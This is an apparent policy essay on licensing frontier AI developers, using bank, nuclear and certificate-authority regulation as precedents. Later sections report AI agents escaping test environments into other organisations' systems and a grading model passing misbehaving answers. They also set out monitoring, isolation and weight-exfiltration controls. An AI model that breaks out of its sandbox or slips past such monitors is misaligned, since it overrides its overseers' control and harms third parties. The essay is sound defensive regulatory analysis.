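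### The standing of risk staff at banks

The best-known evidence on authority is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. They used annual reports and other filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

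Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk the next year, measured by how far the bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days.

These results are more useful for setting licence conditions than a headcount, because the index measures whether the risk officer matters inside the company. But they don't prove that promoting a risk officer makes a bank safer. A board that becomes more cautious may promote the risk officer and cut risky lending at the same time, without the promotion causing the cut. The sample covers large banks in one country, and one crisis dominates it. The study also measures losses to the bank's shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

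Reporting lines seem to matter as well. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive did better in the crisis. Again, the reporting line may not have caused the better performance.

An AI regulator could collect similar facts from every developer, such as the rank and pay of the head of safety and whether that person can approach the board without permission. It should be cautious about making them licence conditions, because a developer required to place its head of safety among its five best-paid executives could comply immediately and still ignore that person's advice.

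### Whether expert directors help

Regulators often want directors who understand the business, but studies of banks have found conflicting effects. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks and found that banks whose boards had less financial experience lost more in the financial crisis. By contrast, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

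The German result may partly reflect ownership, since the weakest boards were mostly at state-owned banks, where politicians held many seats and the business was different. The American result is less surprising because directors work for shareholders, who profit from risk as long as it pays off, and experts can see more ways to take risks.

A director who has trained frontier models would understand a safety report better than a retired politician would, but might also be keener to build the next model. A licence that requires board expertise should specify expertise in the hazards, and at least some of the directors with that expertise should own no shares in the company.

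### Fit and proper tests and named managers

Bank regulators also vet individuals through fit and proper tests, which in Britain cover whether the person manages their own finances soundly. These tests can stop someone with a record of fraud, but they are much weaker at judging competence. In 2010 the regulator at the time approved a new chairman of the Co-operative Bank after a 90-minute interview, although he had hardly worked in banking since his youth. The regulator relied on more experienced deputies to make up for this. Three years later the bank had a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion.

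After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The senior managers regime, which began in March 2016, was the response. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that requirement before the regime started.

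The most relevant case for AI is probably TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the main supplier was ready. The regime made clear who was responsible for this, but the fine was small and came five years after the failure.

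The authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and almost all the companies it surveyed said that behaviour had improved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since companies have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor so, and there were no similar banks outside the regime to compare them with. The main complaints were about slow approvals and paperwork. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed to halve the burden. Fewer jobs would need approval in advance, and a stand-in could serve for longer while an application was pending. The second change carries some risk, given that Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in the year before it failed. The proposals kept individual responsibility, which suggests that even the regime's critics thought it worth the burden.

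A frontier developer could adopt the written statements almost unchanged. One named executive would be accountable for training runs, one for the security of the weights and one for releases, with no gaps between their responsibilities. Under this arrangement, a named executive would have been responsible for OpenAI's research clusters, which the company had not fully monitored.

### Who may stop a training run or a release

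Part 53 requires every nuclear plant to let its licensed operators start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. If an emergency forces the plant to depart from its licence conditions, a senior operator, at minimum, must approve it. The quality assurance rules also require the staff who check the work to be independent of "cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

An AI developer can divide the power to pause training among its staff according to what a mistake would cost. Suppose a six-hour pause wastes $2.5 million of computing, and an AI agent that escaped from the training run could do $2 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 800 chance of preventing the escape. The person on duty should be able to order it alone and should never have to apologise for a false alarm.

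A three-month delay to a release might cost $2 billion, so one engineer shouldn't make that decision alone. The executive responsible for safety should be able to refuse the release, and only the board should be able to overrule the refusal. The board should have to give its reasons in writing and send a copy to the regulator before the model is released. This written record matters more than the executive's veto, because an executive who blocks releases too often will lose the job, while a board that has to put its reasons on file will consider them more carefully.

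A regulator can also test whether staff are able to use their power to stop work by asking for a list of every pause and refusal in the past year, with who ordered each one, how long it lasted and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody at a large developer has stopped anything in a year, either the developer was lucky and nothing needed stopping, or staff are afraid to use that power.

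### Fixed safety budgets and relabelled staff

Some researchers would regulate budgets instead of staff positions. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. A budget share has an advantage over Korea's figure of eight people because the amount grows with the company.

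The one-third spending requirement is otherwise hard to defend as a licence condition. The fraction isn't based on an estimate of how much work there is to do. A developer with a research budget of $30 billion would have to spend $10 billion, enough to employ 10,000 people at $1 million each. It couldn't find that many people with the right skills, so it would spend most of the money on computing, some of it usefully. The required sum would also rise whenever chips became more expensive, even if the danger hadn't changed.

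The larger problem is deciding which work counts as safety work. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so a developer could honestly classify the whole cost as either safety or product development.

Dishonest labelling is likely as well. China used to give companies a large tax cut if their research spending exceeded a fixed share of sales, between 3% and 6% depending on their size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the companies' tax records to estimate that about a quarter of their reported research spending was other spending relabelled as research. The companies also increased their genuine research. A safety quota would probably produce a similar mixture of genuine and relabelled work, and relabelling may be easier because "safety" is a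 vaguer term than "research".

Developers will find it harder to relabel other employees as safety staff if the licence lists duties instead of titles. An inspector can pick ten people at random from the safety register, ask what each did last week, and check the answers against their access rights and the documents they signed. Someone who spent the week on the model's sales pitch doesn't count as safety staff, whatever their title. The inspector should also check whether anyone is listed in two roles that they would have to fill at the same time.

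### When AI agents do the safety work

Developers already use models to monitor and grade other models, and a headcount rule could force them to keep people on tasks that software does better. The nuclear precedent for reducing staff is only partly reassuring. NuScale needed fewer operators because its reactors cool themselves by natural processes that don't depend on anyone's judgement, but a monitoring model, like an operator, has to judge correctly every time.

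ONR's rules for contractors fit better. A nuclear company may contract out almost any work, but it must employ enough competent people to specify the work, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer". A developer could likewise hand most testing to agents if its own staff can still tell good testing from bad. People tend to lose that ability when they stop doing the work themselves, which is a reason to keep examining staff on how to do it.

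The ban on overseeing one's own work matters even more for software, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. If a monitor misses 10% of misconduct, adding a second monitor with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the misses to 1%, but a copy of the first might miss nearly the same 10%. In the hospital-data case at OpenAI, a grading model marked some of the misbehaving model's answers as correct. The licence should therefore require a monitor that differs from the model it watches, and people who check samples of what the monitor has passed.

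A regulator can calculate the limits of human checking. If staff read 1,000 records a day that a monitor has approved, and one in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, they have a 63% chance of finding a case on a given day. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%, and finding a case would take years on average. Human checks therefore can't certify that a monitor rarely fails, although they can catch one that fails often.

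The developer also needs a plan in case it stops trusting its agents. If it suspends them all, it also loses the agents that do the monitoring, and the remaining staff have to keep the weights safe and serve essential customers without them. Minimum staffing should be enough for that reduced operation. The regulator can test this with drills, including the kind that ACRS wanted for NuScale's operators, in which the display looks normal despite a failure. For an AI developer, the failure could be that the monitor has stopped reading half of the agents' records.

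## Setting requirements for facilities and security

Staff can stop an intruder only if their equipment alerts them. A licence can specify that equipment in detail. Korea's even sets the temperature of the server room, but SK Telecom held that licence while storing server passwords in unencrypted files. The best evidence on what such rules achieve comes from certificate authorities, because outsiders can check much of their work and browser makers have expelled several of them.

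### What certificate authorities do

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs to verify that the site really belongs to the bank. The website presents a certificate, a small file that links its name to its encryption key, and a certificate authority signs the file to vouch for the link. Other certificates identify people, so that a notary's electronic signature can count as a handwritten one.

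A thief who wants a dangerous AI model will look for the frontier developer that guards its weights worst. Website security has a similar weakness. Browsers accept a certificate from nearly any certificate authority on their trusted list for nearly any website, so a bank gains little by choosing a careful authority. A thief who breaks into a careless one can forge the bank's certificate and deceive millions of customers. If 100 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of such a break-in every year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 63%.

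### What European law requires

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, amended in 2024, covers authorities whose certificates carry special legal weight, which it classes as "qualified trust service providers". Article 24 contains most of the capacity requirements. A provider must employ staff with the necessary expertise, reliability, experience and qualifications. It must have enough money, or appropriate liability insurance, to pay damages it might owe. Its systems must be trustworthy and protected against modification. It must also keep an up-to-date plan for closing down and report serious breaches within 24 hours. The article sets no numbers for staff, money or system security, although national law can add detail on money.

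A new provider can't start until the national supervisor has considered a report from an accredited auditor, and the provider then needs another audit at least every 24 months. Auditors usually work from European technical standards. They read the provider's policies, visit its premises and sample its records. The provider pays for these audits. The supervisor can also order its own audit at any time.

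### A secure room with an open network

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services such as vehicle registration. It was subject to an early version of the rules in Article 24. Dutch law required sufficient money, expert staff and reliable systems, according to the annex to *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) by OPTA, the telecoms regulator. OPTA registered DigiNotar in 2003. The accounting firm PwC audited it against a European standard, and the law presumed that a provider meeting the standard also met most of the legal requirements.

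The building's physical security was impressive. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), employees had to open an electronic door, pass through a pair of interlocked doors, and then provide a hand scan and a PIN to reach the main servers. The network also looked well designed. It was divided into 24 segments according to best practice, and the most sensitive servers were in a segment that nobody could reach directly from the internet.

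On 17 June 2011, an intruder remotely broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software, and moved from there to the office network. The firewall between the company's network segments had accumulated many exceptions. By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through to the secure segment, and on 10 July produced the first forged certificate.

The interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) lists faults that a visitor to the server room would not have seen. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and weak password gave access to all of them. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. DigiNotar had an intrusion prevention system, but it ran on default settings in front of the firewall, where it produced many false alarms. The servers stored their own logs, which the intruder altered.

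DigiNotar stored its signing keys in special hardware, and an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. Some servers were signing routine lists automatically, which suggests that their keys had been left active. But the card for one set of payment certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in, and the intruder couldn't have forged those certificates without an active key. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the hardware was the same in both cases and the difference was whether someone had put the card away.

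### Forty days of silence

DigiNotar ran a daily automatic check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it immediately showed certificates that nobody had ordered. The company revoked the forgeries it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, and it made no public announcement.

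DigiNotar had missed at least one forged certificate, which let its holder impersonate Google. From 4 August somebody used it to intercept traffic to Google's services, including Gmail. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the forgery, 95% of them in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar found the first forgeries. Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates, had warned a user, who posted the warning on a forum.

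A change of settings could have stopped much of this. Browsers could check a certificate's validity with a DigiNotar server, which returned "good" for any serial number it didn't recognise, the standard response at the time. On 1 September Fox-IT had the server reject unknown numbers instead. If DigiNotar had made that change in July, the server would have rejected the Google certificate for every browser whose check reached it.

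The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and installed its own operational director there. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the justice inspectorate, the affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt six days later. Notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their certificates working until they had replacements, and lost. Fox-IT could not examine two of the computers because the tax and customs administration couldn't do without them.

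OPTA found that DigiNotar had broken the rules on reliable systems and on measures against forgery, but did not cite the rules on money or staff. DigiNotar's receiver objected that the auditors had never complained about the single domain or the lack of central logging. OPTA answered that passing an audit doesn't prove a security measure is adequate, and that it would have found the systems inadequate even without the break-in. That is a fair legal answer, but it means that a registered and audited company was breaking the law. OPTA found out from the newspapers.

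The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government itself protects digital communication with citizens. The Board concluded that senior officials were much too distant from the subject, the trade magazine Computable reported in 2012. It also asked for supervision of whether certificate authorities complied in practice. According to the interior ministry's reply, Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012), OPTA got more staff and began visiting every authority at least once a year. Since January 2012, authorities serving the government had needed a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The agency in charge of government certificates would now commission those tests itself. DigiNotar had already employed a firm to test its defences regularly, so the change in who commissions the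 tests may matter more than the tests themselves.

### Comparing the authorities

In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) offer a much wider comparison than the single case of DigiNotar. They wrote software that applies 220 automatic checks to a certificate, such as whether it has all the required fields, and ran it on 61 million certificates that were valid in July 2017.

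| Authority | Certificates | Share with errors | Decision by browser makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 37 million | 0.00004% | Kept |
| Comodo | 6.7 million | 0.05% | Kept |
| Symantec | 2.8 million | 0.8% | Removal announced in 2017 |
| WoSign | 196,000 | 5% | Removed from 2016 |
| PROCERT | 39 | 100% | Removed in 2017 |

Authorities that issued more certificates generally made fewer errors. Nearly half of all the organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and most of those organisations issued few certificates. Nestlé and Dell, both rich companies, issued a few certificates as a sideline, and every one contained an error. Practice seems a more likely explanation than wealth, since an authority that issues millions of certificates has the reason and the opportunity to get the process right.

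The errors are also mostly clerical. The software can't detect the failure that matters, which is an authority not checking that the applicant owned the website. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at whether clerical errors predict expulsion by the browsers. Among the 16 authorities with more than 100,000 certificates, the correlation was 0.71, or 0.58 when they grouped authorities by parent company. These correlations are high, but all the expelled authorities among the 16 belonged to two companies. Across authorities of all sizes, there was no correlation.

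Automatic checks can be wrong too. An early version of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* wrongly listed seven certificate authorities as having high error rates because of faults in the checking software, which an erratum later corrected. A regulator that relies on such software has to let companies contest the results.

*A Complete Study of P.K.I.* (Serrano, Hadan and Camp, 2019) examined 379 publicly recorded failures by certificate authorities. Software bugs caused about a quarter of them, and nearly a fifth occurred because authorities misread the rules or didn't know them. In other cases, the authority put its business ahead of the rules. Better buildings would have prevented few of these failures. Like any list of published incidents, the study is subject to reporting bias.

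A facilities requirement still excludes the worst cases. In 2015 the Chinese certificate authority CNNIC gave signing powers to MCS Holdings, which then forged certificates for Google. According to SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, MCS had no technical infrastructure for running an authority. An inspector would have noticed this quickly.

### Eleven people against a large company

Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. It later reported that in June 2017 it had 11 full-time staff and a yearly budget of $2.61 million. Symantec, which then owned several of the oldest certificate authorities, had revenue of about $4 billion a year from all its businesses.

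In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec's staff had created test certificates for Google's websites without permission. Two years later Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise outside companies that checked applicants on its behalf, and put the number of affected certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec disputed this and said only 127 were faulty. Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates anyway, and Symantec sold the business. In 2024 Google announced that it would also end Chrome's trust in certificates from Entrust, another long-established certificate authority, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Earlier that year Entrust had been slow to revoke thousands of faulty certificates because replacing them would inconvenience its customers.

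So above a modest minimum, money doesn't separate good authorities from bad ones. Let's Encrypt had two other advantages. Its software handles every step, from checking that an applicant controls a website to signing the certificate, so nobody can skip one. It also runs few separate systems. Kumar and colleagues found that at most large authorities, a single signing system issued most of the faulty certificates, probably because different systems used different software. Symantec had inherited the systems of the rivals it bought.

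The comparison isn't quite fair. Let's Encrypt issues only the simplest type of certificate, which confirms control of a website. Symantec and Entrust also confirmed that a company legally existed, which requires people. Automation can also repeat one mistake many times. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a single bug had affected about three million certificates. It disclosed the bug that day, but left more than a million of the certificates in place rather than break the websites that used them.

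Public certificate logs may have improved certificate authorities' conduct more than any requirement for their premises. Gasser (2018) explains that Google began developing the logs in response to DigiNotar. Authorities submit each new certificate to independent logs that anyone can search, and the main browsers now reject certificates without proof of submission. A website's owner can use the logs to spot a forged certificate quickly, though they don't prevent forgery. By contrast, DigiNotar's forged Google certificate went unrevoked for 50 days. Google caught Symantec's test certificates in 2015 by reading the logs.

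AI developers can borrow both ideas in part. At any time of day, software can check whether a request to copy model weights meets the rules, and block it if it doesn't. A public log of who accessed the weights would help thieves, but the developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of its access log every hour. If anyone later deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. This check would have exposed DigiNotar's intruder, and would also expose a company that destroyed its own logs, as KT did. It wouldn't reveal an event that the system had never recorded.

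### Security levels for model weights

The best-known scale for model weight security comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels, each set by the strongest attack that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attack | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
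| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights* recommends 167 measures, matched to its security levels. Some concern equipment, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. Many more concern configuration, such as reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can access them. According to the report, level 5 was not yet attainable, and reaching it would take years of work and help from governments.

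The levels remain voluntary because neither the three state laws nor the EU's AI Act sets a standard of protection. A draft of the European code of practice used level 3 as a minimum, but under the final version, developers themselves define which attackers they will keep out, including criminals and insiders.

Developers' own statements are hard to compare. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections against criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and targeted attacks by states, which puts them slightly below level 3. xAI's August 2025 framework aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended level 2 for models that seriously help with biological weapons and level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but Google did not claim to have reached level 4. Given Anthropic's warning to investors about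 AI-driven progress, the gap between recommended and announced protection could soon matter a great deal.

A licence can't simply require "level 3", because the level is a prediction about attacks that haven't happened. The regulator could test the prediction by hiring ten skilled people to attempt a theft over several months. That would cost about $1 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. Nobody can hire 1,000 people and spend $1 billion to test level 5, so for the top levels a regulator would have to judge the design, with help from its country's intelligence agencies. The figures may also be out of date, because an attacker in 2026 can use AI agents for much of the work, and ten people might now manage what once took many more.

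For these reasons the licence should list the most important measures, and an inspector should test each one. One example is a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over a fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes. If the servers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. The inspector can test the limit by trying to send out a large dummy file.

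### Isolated test environments

RAND's levels are about keeping thieves out. A developer also has to keep its own agents in while it trains and tests them, and several agents at OpenAI got into other organisations' systems in 2026. A requirement for isolated test environments would have to settle at least these points:

- Connections. The environment has no route to the internet. Agents that need software packages or web pages get them from stored copies.
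- Credentials. No real password or access key is present. The developer plants fake ones, and any attempt to use them sets off an alarm.
- Records. Logs leave through a one-way link to a server that the agent can't reach, which is also what Fox-IT advised for certificate authorities.
- Shutdown. The switch that stops the run is outside the environment, within reach of the person on duty.
- Exceptions. Every hole in the barrier has a named owner and an expiry date, after which it closes by itself.

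The last point may be the most valuable, because DigiNotar's network segmentation failed through the exceptions made to it. A firewall rule added for a week's work tends to stay for years because nobody remembers whether removing it would break something.

Agents will work on the live internet after release, so a developer that tests them only in full isolation will learn less about how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and learned something important from what the model did. The licence could allow such tests if an executive approves each one, a person watches it live, and software blocks every action that would change somebody else's system. The developer should first run the same test in isolation, where the model can attack only simulated third parties.

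### What to test and how often

Occasional inspections are enough for physical measures such as locked doors, but yearly inspections are nearly useless for configuration, because a firewall rule can be changed in a minute without any visible sign. DigiNotar's intruder took 23 days to get from the web servers to the first forged certificate. A one-day inspection on a random date each year would have had about a 6% chance of falling within that period.

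A fault that appears at a random time goes undiscovered for half the testing interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and twelve hours with daily ones. The regulator can choose the interval according to how quickly someone could exploit the fault. Certificate authorities and browser makers agreed on similar rules after the DigiNotar breach, including weekly configuration reviews, vulnerability scans every three months and a yearly penetration test. AI developers need shorter intervals because an AI agent can find and exploit a gap within minutes.

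| What to test | How | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, guards and backup power | An inspector visits | Yearly |
| Known software flaws | An automatic scan, with four days to fix critical ones | Weekly |
| Firewall rules and access rights | Software compares them with the approved list | Daily |
| Limits on outgoing data | A dummy file tries to leave | Monthly, and after any network change |
| Isolation of test environments | A harmless program tries to get out | Before every run, and continuously during it |
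| Alarms and logs | The regulator plants an incident | At random, several times a month |
| The whole defence | Hired attackers, chosen by the regulator | Yearly |

Software has to do most of the checking. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test machines, ten of which can reach the internet when they should not. An inspector who examines 50 machines at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten, while a program can test all 1,000 every hour.

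The developer must also make sure that the tests are running. DigiNotar's daily check would have caught the first forgeries nine days earlier if it had worked. Each check should report every time it succeeds, and an alarm should sound when a report fails to arrive. The regulator should change its own tests from time to time, because a developer could block the one route that the regulator's program always tries. Kumar and colleagues saw a slight risk of this kind with certificate authorities, which might learn to pass the automatic checks and neglect their larger problems.

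A failed isolation test should automatically prevent the run from starting. If the failure only produces a report, the agents may be running before anyone reads it.

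## Examining applicants and supervising them after the licence

A developer can pass every equipment test on inspection day and neglect the equipment afterwards. A regulator therefore has to judge the whole organization, first from its application and then over years of supervision. Experienced regulators have made serious mistakes at both stages. Japan's nuclear regulator approved a company that later left its largest plant open to intruders. American supervisors gave good ratings to a bank that was about to fail and to a reactor whose steel lid was corroding through.

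### The steps of an examination

| Step | What the regulator can learn | What it has to judge for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Who owns and runs the company, what it plans to build, what money it has | Whether anything important is missing |
| Document review | Whether the accounts, staffing plan and safety case agree with one another | Whether the safety argument holds |
| Site inspection | Whether the people and equipment exist and work | Which systems to test |
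| Interviews | Whether managers and staff describe the same procedures | Whether their technical answers are right |
| Conditional approval | Whether the company does what it promised, on time | Whether the restrictions really limit the harm |
| Full licence | How the company copes at full size | Whether results from the restricted period still apply |
| Periodic review | What has changed | Whether small changes add up to a different company |
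| Loss of the licence | Whether the company can shut down safely | How much evidence is enough to act |

Applicants write their own documents, so reviewers learn most by checking those documents against each other. Suppose a developer forecasts three times as many AI agents next year but budgets for a monitoring team of the same size. It may expect software to handle the extra monitoring, or it may not have noticed the mismatch, and it should have to explain which. During site visits, inspectors should choose for themselves which machines to inspect and which shift to observe.

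Interviews are most useful when several people answer the same question separately. An examiner could ask the head of safety, a researcher and the engineer on duty to explain who can stop tonight's training run and how. If they give three different answers, the written procedure isn't in use.

The regulator can make its decisions in stages. Japan licenses nuclear reactors this way, according to a 2021 briefing by its Nuclear Regulation Authority. A company needs permission to install the reactor, then approval of the detailed design and of its operating safety rules, and inspections continue for as long as the plant runs. An AI regulator could likewise approve the protection of the model weights before training starts and decide on release once test results exist. A failure at one stage should block the next, whereas Korea's points system lets good marks in one area make up for bad marks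 in another.

### Restricted starts for new banks

A new bank has trouble hiring staff and raising money without a licence, and a regulator is reluctant to license a bank without staff or money. Britain addresses this with an optional stage called mobilisation, in which the Bank of England authorises the new bank but caps its total deposits at £50,000 for up to 12 months while it finishes setting up.

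| | To start with restrictions | To open fully |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Finished | Finished |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key managers, and normally at least two independent directors |
| Capital | Enough for the restricted period | Usually more |
| Computer systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Working |
| Policies and procedures | Planned | Finished |

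The bank can't spend its required capital on setting up its operations. It sends the regulator its board papers every month and has to prove that it has completed each task before the cap comes off. If it misses the deadline or falls short of the standard, it may lose its authorisation. The Bank of England says new banks often underestimate how long their computer systems will take. It treats a bank's ability to keep to its own plan as important evidence about its management, which a document review could not supply.

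American regulators rely more on extra capital and closer supervision in a bank's early years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, long expected new banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets for three years. In 2009, after many young banks failed, it extended this period to seven years, then returned to three in 2016. The FDIC had noticed that troubled young banks tended to grow fast, depend on unstable funding and depart from the business plans it had approved. Its researchers later found that banks founded between 2000 and 2008 failed more than twice as often as small established ones.

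The economist Robert DeYoung found that new banks are at first less likely to fail than old ones, because they still have their founders' money. After a few years they become more likely to fail, and only later does the difference fade. A clean first year is therefore weak evidence, and a regulator that relaxes after 12 months may do so just before failure becomes more likely. British supervisors keep watching after the cap comes off. The Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)* describes a routine for new banks that includes monthly calls, a yearly site visit and a formal review about a year after launch.

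A restricted start would suit a new AI developer, but the restriction has to limit the worst that could happen. Britain can accept a bank with unfinished computer systems because its customers have only £50,000 in it in total. Limiting an AI developer's customers wouldn't limit the harm in the same way, since a thief can steal a model that has no customers. The licence should instead cap the computing power the developer may use for training, keep its agents off the live internet, and require security for the weights to be finished by the first day, while letting the developer finish customer support and billing later.

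### TEPCO's fitness to run a nuclear plant

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. In September 2013 it applied to restart reactors 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews every applicant's technical ability, but in this case it also examined whether TEPCO was fit to be an operator.

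The authority gave TEPCO's managers seven principles and asked them to respond. According to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, the authority's report concluded that meetings with the managers in August 2017 had shown the company's sincerity, determination and safety-first attitude in dealing with the accident. An editorial in The Japan Times (2017) called the screening "less than convincing".

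The Nuclear Regulation Authority gave its approval on 27 December 2017. Its *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社の原子炉設置者としての適格性に係る判断（平成29年12月27日）の再確認結果* (2023) repeats the double-negative finding that there was no reason to conclude that TEPCO lacked the technical ability to install the reactors and run them properly. The authority also made TEPCO write its managers' promises into the plant's operating safety rules, so that inspectors could enforce them. In May 2020 the authority's staff were still reviewing the new text.

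By then the plant's intruder detectors were already failing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it emerged in March 2021 that 15 places had been open to unauthorised entry for a year. In September 2020 an employee had used a colleague's ID card to enter the central control room. The authority rated the failures red, the worst of four levels and one it had never given before. On 14 April 2021 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so no reactor there could start. In a 2024 briefing, the authority's staff traced the failures partly to a belief within TEPCO that the company had no bad people.

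Both failures happened after 2017, so they don't prove that TEPCO was unfit when the authority approved it. But an attitude like that is unlikely to have developed in three years, and the managers could have been sincere and still not known about it. The authority knew what the managers intended, but it also needed to know how long the plant took to repair a broken detector.

The second examination relied much more on what TEPCO did. Inspectors spent 4,268 hours on the security failures, about two and a half years of work for one person. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社に対する平成29年の適格性判断の再確認に係る原子力規制庁による確認結果* (2023) lists the three criteria for rechecking the company's fitness as findings from ordinary inspections, findings from the extra inspections, and TEPCO's record of keeping its promises. Inspectors checked that record at the plant in September and October 2023, and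 at headquarters in October and November.

On 27 December 2023 the authority lifted the ban, as World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* reports, and upheld its 2017 finding. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said that improving the company's culture was still to come and that "we are only at the starting line", according to JAIF.

*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that reactor 6 restarted in the first half of 2026. In late November TEPCO announced that reactor 7 would start more than a year late because the company is behind schedule on a counter-terrorism facility (*Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, Haberler, 2026). A construction delay isn't misconduct, and it is too early to tell whether the second examination judged the company more accurately than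 the first.

An AI regulator should require applicants to prove they are fit, instead of looking for a reason to call them unfit. It could ask each developer for a list of its last 50 security faults, with the dates each one began, was discovered and ended, and check a sample against the original logs. A developer too new to have such a record should get only a restricted licence.

### Silicon Valley Bank

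Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It grew to more than $200 billion in assets and failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Many of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose.

In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of SVB Financial Group (SVBFG) and found that its staff had been slow to see problems and act on them. Supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory for 2018, 2019 and 2020. Yet they wrote to the bank in 2019 that its risk management still needed significant work, and in 2020 that its risk department did not have enough authority, tools or resources. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors kept the good rating because the bank was profitable and its weaknesses hadn't yet cost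 it anything.

Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank didn't keep up with its growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision for the bank by at least three years. Between 2017 and 2019 supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank each year even as it grew quickly. Senior officials worried that supervisors would apply the stricter rules too early, so nobody prepared for the change. The bank passed the new threshold in February 2021, and the San Francisco office asked for 12 more supervisors in March, the Federal Reserve found.

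The new, more experienced team found serious faults at the bank during its first big examination that autumn. It considered lowering the bank's rating in November but waited, partly because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months before. Supervisors lowered the rating in August 2022 and then began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing the faults. They were still drafting it when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade.

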